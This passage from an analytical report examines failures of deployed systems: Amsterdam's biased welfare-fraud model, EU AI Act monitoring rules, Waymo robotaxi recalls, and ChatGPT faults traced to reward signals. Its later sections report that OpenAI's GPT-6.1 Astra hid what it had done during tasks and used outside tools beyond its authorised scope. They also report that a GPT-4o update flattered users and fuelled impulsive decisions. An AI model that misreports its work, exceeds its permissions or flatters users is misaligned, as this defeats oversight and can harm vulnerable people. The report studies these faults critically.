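Officials argued that selection by caseworkers was also biased. The city checked its caseworkers' choices and found that they wrongly selected women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that returning to the old process was itself a decision, because that process had biases too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct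 systematically. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several times.

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others that advises the city, opposed Smart Check from the start. Its comments led the developers to remove age and some other inputs. In March 2022 it still asked the city to stop, writing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always thought so. She and other advocates wanted the city to address rising living costs and its own distrust of recipients instead.

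Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that data about past behaviour is not a legitimate basis for judging what an individual will do. He also warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall but unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The size of the pilot supports this last point. Splitting 1,600 applications by gender, nationality and parenthood gives eight groups averaging 200 each. If the model wrongly flagged 20 people in a group of 200, its true rate of wrongful flags for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 15%.

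The officials were right that a fair comparison has to include the caseworkers, and their own measurements support this. Those measurements are a reason to examine how caseworkers select applications for investigation, but they don't show that Smart Check was better. In the pilot, it was no more accurate than caseworkers, sent more people to investigators, and was biased against the same groups. The council's argument from the 3% figure is weaker than it looks, because Smart Check searched for serious errors as well as fraud, and because caseworkers face the same low rate. More than half of the caseworkers' investigations of applications also found no wrongdoing. A better pilot would not have answered the objection in principle, which doesn't depend on any of these numbers.

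Harry Bodaar, who advises the city on welfare policy, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still includes the pre-pilot finding that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### What EU law requires after deployment

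The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. Both cities' systems would very probably qualify. The main duties after deployment fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed under its own name. A city that builds its own model is therefore both a provider and a user.

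Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. They must follow a written monitoring plan included in the system's technical documentation. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises the market. They usually have up to 15 days after learning of the incident, and less time for deaths, widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can count even if nobody is physically harmed. An applicant who receives a needless home visit cannot tell whether the model flags her group too often. Someone has to compare the groups to find out, so reports of discrimination depend on the monitoring.

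In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives as reasons the late preparation of technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) give these dates:

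| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Most of the Act, including Articles 72 and 73 |
| September 2, 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules that define high-risk systems in areas such as welfare and set requirements for them |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply |

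The postponement leaves Articles 72 and 73 in force, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems do not yet apply to welfare. Cities will therefore probably have no duty under these articles to monitor their welfare systems or report incidents before December 2027. If a city puts a system into service before then, it can wait until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the system's design in the meantime.

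Checking for bias also requires data on the characteristics that a fair model is supposed to leave out. The amended Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when they cannot otherwise detect or correct bias. They must restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

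## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

When a driverless taxi passes a stopped school bus, the error is visible to the public and often to a camera on the bus, whereas a welfare applicant usually cannot tell that a model has wrongly flagged her. School districts, reporters and federal investigators have closely documented the taxis' fault, and Waymo has explained how an update caused it.

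Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. Its software uses machine learning to recognise other road users and predict what they will do. When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on its side. Other drivers must generally stop and wait until the signals are off.

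### How an update made the cars drive on

Waymo explained the failure in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that change, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

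Sculley and colleagues warned about this kind of regression. The older feature began to cause the problem because engineers changed the predictions it relied on.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Date of the faulty release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| September 22 | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
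| October 30 | Waymo decides on a hotfix |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs the hotfix in stages |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall report, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo took 38 days from the first known event to decide on a hotfix, and 56 days to get it into every car. Waymo linked no collisions to the fault, but it did link 12 traffic citations, all from September 25 to November 14.

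Waymo's own monitoring detected the September 22 event, and in October its engineers noticed that the cars were passing school buses more often. The regulator learned of the problem from the press. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta, also on September 22, in which a car came out of a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of a bus near children getting off. The two descriptions differ, so these may be separate events.

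A staged release would probably not have revealed this fault. NHTSA estimated that Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, which comes to 18 million miles in the nine weeks between broad deployment and the end of the repair. They received twelve citations in that time, or one per 1.5 million miles. At that rate, a four-week trial on 1% of the cars would cover about 80,000 miles and have a 5% chance of producing a citation. Even if there were ten illegal passes for every citation, the trial would more likely than not have included none. Simulated encounters with stopped buses are a better test for such a rare fault, but Waymo does not explain in its report why its tests did not reveal it.

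A rollback would also have removed the fault, but it would have undone the release's other changes.

### What a software recall involves

Waymo's recall of 3,067 robotaxis did not remove them from the road, although Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) states that it did. Waymo had finished updating the cars two weeks before it decided on a recall, and it had no other owners to notify because it owned all of them.

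Legally, a recall is a manufacturer's notice to NHTSA that a product has a safety defect, which the manufacturer must then remedy. The manufacturer submits a report describing the defect, the vehicles affected, the events that led to the decision and the remedy, and NHTSA publishes it. If the manufacturer has no final remedy yet, it must describe one later in an amended report, as NHTSA instructed Waymo to do in another case in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The manufacturer must also send NHTSA eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones.

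NHTSA can also demand information. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo on December 3 to provide every known incident with video, the tests it had run, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. A company that fails to answer can be fined up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

If a remedy seems not to have worked, the agency can open a *recall query* to investigate whether it was adequate. A query can lead to a new or wider recall.

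### Austin asks for a pause

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times in the autumn of 2025 when a Waymo car illegally passed one of its buses. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that five of the 19 incidents came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Those five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because Waymo was still installing it until November 17 and some of the cars involved may not have had it yet.

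The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children usually board and leave buses. On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent software fixes sufficient.

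By early January 2026 the district's count had reached 20, and two more incidents followed on January 12 and 14.

### The remote worker who answered "No"

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, has published a preliminary account of the January 12 incident. The account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), relies partly on video.

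At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on a street in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The car sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff, who advise its cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver went by. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. The driver behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

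The recall report attributes the autumn incidents to the software's calculation that the cars were blocking a bus. In January, the car stopped correctly but drove on after a worker gave it wrong information. The November hotfix changed how the software weighed waiting against clearing the way, so it would not correct a worker's mistake.

Mistakes by remote workers can limit how safe a system becomes. Suppose cars ask for help at 10% of stopped buses and workers answer wrongly 1% of the time. Workers' errors alone will then cause the cars to pass one stopped bus in every 1,000, however good the driving software is. Waymo could require a second worker to confirm a "No", or keep the car in place while its cameras detect an extended arm. Under either rule, cars would block traffic more often when they mistake another vehicle for a school bus.

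On December 3, five weeks before the January incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance near stopped buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. The NTSB has not yet determined the incident's probable cause. Whatever the cause, the pause Austin had asked for would have prevented the incident, because it happened during the morning pick-up.

### Most known incidents came after the fix

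On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether the school bus remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. NHTSA said it opened the query because most of the incidents identified in its first investigation had happened after Waymo finished the update on November 17, 2025. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, states that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and mentions six violations recorded by schools in Atlanta.

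NHTSA has not published its total count of Waymo school bus incidents. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency's filing marks the number as confidential. Waymo's own report still allows a minimum to be calculated. If NHTSA's total includes the 12 citations from before the repair was finished, and most of the incidents came afterward, then at least 13 did.

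A majority of incidents after the fix does not by itself mean that the fix failed. Let n be the number of stopped buses that the cars meet in a period, p the share they illegally pass, and q the share of those passes that somebody reports. With 1 for the period before the fix and 2 for the period after it, most of the expected reports will come from after the fix if

n₂ · p₂ · q₂ > n₁ · p₁ · q₁.

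The period after the fix was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine school weeks before November 17, 2025, and roughly 35 school weeks passed between that date and the opening of the query. With the same amount of driving and reporting per week, a fix that did nothing would leave 35 of every 44 reports, or 80%, in the later period. A fix that halved the rate would leave 66% there. The share would fall below half only if the fix had cut the rate by about three-quarters or more. (This leaves out any incidents from before mid-September 2025, which would add to the earlier count.)

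More driving would raise the later count further. Waymo's fleet grew from 3,067 vehicles in the December 2025 recall to 4,488 in November 2026, though the query covers only some of those. Reporting probably improved too, because by December 2025 the Austin district was keeping a count, the press was following the story, and NHTSA had ordered Waymo to disclose every incident it knew of. The January 12 incident also shows that some later passes had a different cause from the one the hotfix addressed.

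NHTSA's statement is consistent with a fix that prevented most of the incidents or none of them, but not with one that prevented them all. Children's safety depends on whether the cars stay stopped, whatever the reason they move, so by that standard the fix was inadequate.

Waymo replied in a statement to Reuters and TechCrunch, quoted by Bot Mutiny, that it had made "significant improvements" near school buses and had "received no citations since March". If that is right, it is substantial evidence of improvement. The cars received 12 citations in about seven weeks in the autumn of 2025. At that rate, they would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026.

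But a car is cited only if somebody notices it passing a stopped bus and a police force or school district acts on it, so a lack of citations does not show that the cars stopped every time. The reply also implies that citations continued until March, about four months after Waymo finished installing the hotfix. The hotfix probably removed one cause, and later changes dealt with others.

### Flooded roads and freeway construction

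In two recalls in 2026, Waymo first kept its cars out of the conditions in which they failed, which it had refused to do in Austin.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but still drove in. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and describes these restrictions as an interim remedy. They make cars less likely to encounter floods on fast roads, but a car that does encounter one may still drive into it. In May, Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA told it to describe that remedy in an amended report.

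According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on April 11 and 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars received information about planned closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

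In June, Waymo filed a recall for 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists the freeway restriction as the interim remedy. The final remedy was new software, which Waymo installed between June 16 and June 29. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the cars when they might be in one. Freeway rides began to resume on June 25.

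That remedy also failed, and Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company released an update on November 6 to keep its cars away from such lanes, and that three cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later. None of the 11 incidents involved a collision or an injury.

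California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety". Besides the construction zones, the department pointed to a car that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" but withdrew from freeways in its other markets too. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. The department has not set a date for lifting it.

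Waymo resumed freeway driving twice, first after improving its information about closures and then after introducing new software. Both times, its cars later entered closed lanes. The restriction protected people while it was in place and gave engineers time to make and test these changes, but the tests did not predict how the cars would perform on real freeways.

Waymo may have had commercial reasons for treating the school buses differently. Its cars can still take most passengers by other roads when they avoid freeways, while Austin's request would have stopped service altogether at certain hours. The reason Waymo gave was that it had already fixed its software, but the January incidents were evidence against this.

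### Eight recalls

Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, 2026. One is for the closed freeway lanes, and the other is for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals and something then briefly blocked the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists 4,488 vehicles for each recall, apparently the whole fleet.

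| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | First response | State of the final remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Risk of hitting chains, gates and similar barriers | 1,212 | Software update, November 2024 | Installed before the recall |
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software hotfix | Installed by November 17, 2025; under federal review |
| May 2026 | Driving into flooded roads | 3,791 | Scope restriction | In development in May 2026 |
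| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Scope restriction | Installed by June 29, 2026; similar incidents from October |
| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Software update, then scope restriction | In development |
| November 2026 | Failing to obey manual traffic control | 4,488 | Software update | Installed by November 6, 2026 |

Waymo has probably issued eight recalls. *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis After Fleet Blows Through Freeway Construction Zones*, from the car site Guessing Headlights, counts the June 2026 recall as the company's sixth, which leaves two from before May 2025. The two November recalls bring the total to eight. The site is a weak source for the first six, but its count fits the recalls listed here.

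The number of recalls is a poor measure of safety. A company that files a recall for every fault it finds will have more recalls than one that updates its software without filing. The numbers of vehicles recalled can't be added together either, because most of these recalls cover largely the same cars. It matters more that similar incidents happened after two of the remedies.

### Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers

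Waymo responds to criticism of such faults by citing its crash record. In December 2025, its own data showed that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, regardless of fault, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By November 2026, the company was reporting 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

These figures compare two rates. If Waymo's cars have c crashes in m miles without a human driver, and people driving in comparable conditions have h crashes per mile, then

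reduction = 1 − (c/m) / h.

The human crash rate, h, is hard to estimate. It varies with the city, the type of road and the time of day, so a fair benchmark has to match where and when the robotaxis drive. People also leave many minor crashes unreported, while robotaxis record all of theirs. Unless the analysts correct for this, the comparison makes Waymo look worse on minor crashes than it is. Serious crashes are much harder to miss, but there are few of them. Suppose the benchmark predicts 100 serious crashes and the robotaxis have five. The reduction is 95%, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 98%. Waymo's change from 91% to 95% could therefore be partly due to chance.

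Waymo produced these figures itself and has an interest in the result, but the reported advantage is so large that moderate errors in the benchmark would not reverse it. If the true human crash rate were half of Waymo's benchmark, a reported 95% reduction would still be a 90% reduction. On this evidence, Waymo's cars probably have far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers, at least on the kinds of road where they have driven most.

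The average reveals much less about a single faulty release. The school bus fault caused no collisions, so it doesn't appear in the crash figures. Even a dangerous regression could be hard to see there. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, and the faulty release was in wide use for about 18 million miles. If serious crashes had doubled during those nine weeks, a 91% reduction calculated over 120 million miles would have fallen only to about 90%.

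We also can't tell from the averages whether the cars behave well around children. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating. A careful human driver might also have hit the child, or might have slowed down more on seeing a crossing guard and other children.

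The most useful comparison would be the share of stopped school buses that robotaxis and human drivers illegally pass on the same streets. Five human drivers also passed the bus in Austin on January 12, and Waymo's Safety Board looked at human rates before it decided on the 2025 recall. The count of encounters that NHTSA requested in December 2025 would supply the missing figure for Waymo's cars, but the agency did not include it when it announced the recall query.

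## Two ChatGPT faults traced to reward signals: flattery and goblins

A chatbot's flattery is harder to recognise as a fault than a car driving past a stopped school bus, because users may like being flattered. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT, released an update that made the chatbot noticeably more flattering, and withdrew it within days. From late 2025, ChatGPT also mentioned goblins more and more often. OpenAI traced both faults to scores it had used in training.

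### How reward signals shape a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a language model trained on a very large body of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem of the flattery fault, describes the two steps that follow. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, engineers train the model on examples of good replies written by people or by existing models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt and each reply receives a score. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

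The score combines several *reward signals*. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. If signal i gives a reply the score rᵢ and has the weight wᵢ, the total reward is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

Training favours any behaviour that raises the reward R, including habits nobody meant to encourage. Each signal's weight matters as much as the signal itself, because a signal that discourages a bad habit stops working if other signals outweigh it.

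### Several small changes in one update

The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had put into ChatGPT in May 2024 and updated several times since. For each major update, engineers typically tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one model and then tested the result.

The update that reached all users on April 25, 2025 included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

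An example with invented scores shows how this can happen.

| Signal | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Candid reply's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| Thumbs signal | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| 80% main, 20% thumbs | 7.4 | 6.6 | +0.8 |

With the main signal alone, training favours the candid reply by two points. Giving the thumbs signal a 20% weight cuts that lead to 0.8. Suppose two other changes each reduce the lead by 0.5. The candid reply stays ahead if either change is made alone or combined only with the thumbs signal. All three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.2, and training begins to favour it. Engineers who tested each change separately would not have seen this reversal.

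OpenAI had a good reason to use the buttons, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it acknowledged that users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. It had also seen memory make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. OpenAI didn't publish the weights or an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't check how much each change contributed.

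By OpenAI's account, the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that such behaviour can be a safety problem, especially for people's mental health. Engineers call the whole pattern *sycophancy*.

### Good test results and a vague warning

OpenAI put the update through its usual checks before release.

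| Check | What OpenAI examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Expert testers | How the model seemed in conversation | Some found it slightly off |
| Small user trial | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

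None of these checks measured flattery, although OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release checks.

The user trial was especially unlikely to reveal the fault because OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just trained the model to improve. A more flattering model would tend to do better in such a trial. Without a separate measure of flattery, a larger trial or a slower staged release would only have made the misleading result more certain.

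The only warning came from the expert testers, who talk with each new model before its release. Some reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and flattery was not on their list of things to look for. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against the update's good results. It released the update, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

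*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) is a commentary on OpenAI's postmortem by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models. He considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting automated tests and user trials over its testers.

That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI has not said how often its testers have similar misgivings about updates that turn out well. The more often they do, the less informative this warning was. Either way, even a vague doubt was a good reason to look more closely. OpenAI could have given the old and new models the same bad business plans and angry messages and compared the replies. That would probably have exposed the fault, since it became obvious within a weekend of ordinary use.

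The fault was more serious because many people were now asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI said it had seen less of a year earlier. Agreeing too readily with somebody who plans to stop taking a medicine can do much more harm than overpraising a poem. The safety tests included some questions about health and suicide, but they were not designed to check whether the model was too agreeable.

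### The weekend repair

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It monitored user feedback and internal measurements over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began rolling back to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

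The flattering version was therefore in general use for about four days. Users had little way of knowing why ChatGPT had become so agreeable, because OpenAI had expected the changes to be subtle and had not announced them. It later admitted that its release notes contained too little information, and promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

The rollback removed the faulty version, but any later model that OpenAI trains partly on users' approval can also learn to flatter. OpenAI did not say whether it had dropped the thumbs signal or given it less weight. The company said it was adding tests for flattery to its release checks, which should give engineers a chance to catch the fault if it returns.

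### Goblins and the "Nerdy" personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much less harmful fault that was harder to remove. In November 2025, after the launch of the GPT-5.1 model, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked ChatGPT's replies for verbal habits, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

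A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. Its system prompt instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language.

Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but for 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%. Mentions per response were therefore higher in Nerdy responses by a factor of

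(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78.

The cause isn't clear from these shares, because the prompt asked for playfulness and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk about fantasy games more than others. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies the model had written for the same task during training, some with creature words and some without. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. Users' interests cannot explain the difference in scores, because the replies being compared were written for the same task.

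The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the habit spread to responses without them. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. For example, if the rate with the instructions doubled from 78 to 156 mentions per 10,000 responses, the rate without them would have roughly doubled from 1 to 2. Most users would hardly have noticed such an increase in a single conversation.

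OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins fell. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as other users, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. The remaining third came from responses to users who had not asked for a nerdy style.

### How GPT-5.5 inherited the habit

OpenAI describes a loop in which replies that a model writes during training become training examples. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the favoured replies mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often. Engineers then use some of the model's replies for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit. These examples need not include the Nerdy instructions, so a later model can learn the habit as part of its ordinary style.

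When each model learns from the previous model's replies, engineers have to clean the data as well as remove the reward to bring the rate down. Suppose the reward doubles the rate of goblin mentions in each round of training. After three rounds, a rate of 1 in 10,000 replies becomes 8 in 10,000. If engineers then remove the reward but keep using the old replies, the doubling stops, but the next model may still learn to mention goblins in about 8 of every 10,000 replies.

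OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. The filter needed some care because many animals belong in ordinary answers. Investigators identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had begun training it before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they started testing the model in Codex. OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, yet the model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of text characters and got something closer to a goblin.

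A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". This fits OpenAI's explanation, but the company did not report training the same model without those examples, which would have shown how much of the habit came from them. The evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured goblins is stronger than the evidence about how the habit reached GPT-5.5.

OpenAI gave the model a standing instruction in Codex instead of retraining it. The Decoder reports that the instruction forbids GPT-5.5 to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. This was a sensible choice for a harmless habit because retraining takes a long time, but the tendency remained in the model. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature references.

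A rollback worked for the flattery because the fault was confined to one update and the earlier version was still available. Going back from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 would have reduced the goblins without eliminating them, and users would have lost the newer model's other improvements. A rollback also doesn't change the training data, so if engineers have already copied a faulty model's replies into the data for its successor, the successor can still learn the fault.

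Mentions of goblins were also unusually easy to trace, because anyone can search for the word. If a model's flattering replies entered the training data in the same way, engineers could not find them by searching for a word. A person or another model would have to judge whether each reply agreed with the user because the user was right. OpenAI has not reported that the flattery of April 2025 spread this way, but any habit that training rewarded could have done so.

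### Whether behaviour faults now block launches

After the flattery fault, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for stopping a launch, as it already did with other safety risks. It listed hallucination (invented facts), deception, and problems with reliability and personality. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a release. It also promised to act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions even when user trials looked good.

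The first evidence was mixed. Half a year after the promise, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, and some users found its manner overfamiliar. OpenAI does not say whether any tester had raised this before the launch. With GPT-5.5, staff saw the goblins during testing, and OpenAI dealt with them through an instruction. Holding back a model over goblins would have been excessive, so this case is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a more serious fault.

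In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It released the model on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and that the company had strengthened its protections against harmful use. The delay concerned the model's capabilities, and OpenAI's pre-launch testing for dangerous capabilities began well before the flattery fault.

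OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, is much better evidence. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. OpenAI cancelled the launch in late September. Explaining the decision to the Wall Street Journal, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026). One tested whether the model stayed within the scope that users had authorised, and the other whether it truthfully reported what it had done.

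*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) gives more detail from the same interview. The model tried to hide what it had or had not done during a task. It also used outside tools and services beyond what its assignment called for, without asking permission. OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, so holding it back meant giving up something valuable.

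OpenAI caught this regression before deployment, and deception was among the faults that it had promised in 2025 would block a launch, so the promise seems to have had some effect. But OpenAI's tests detected both of GPT-6.1's faults, whereas in April 2025 the tests looked good and only the testers' impressions were unfavourable. OpenAI promised to block launches in that situation too, and no public case shows that it has done so. Such cases may exist, since a company has little reason to announce that it delayed an update because some testers disliked it.

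### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over users' objections.

The protests show that withdrawing a chatbot can upset users who have become attached to it, a problem that does not arise with a sepsis alert. Few people had time to get used to the flattering update before OpenAI rolled it back, but by August some had been talking to GPT-4o for more than a year. Their attachment does not prove that the model was harming them, since people also relied on it for work and disliked adapting to a new one. It is not good evidence that the model was safe either, because OpenAI had already learned from the thumbs ratings that users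 can approve of replies that are bad for them.

### The lawsuits and OpenAI's answer

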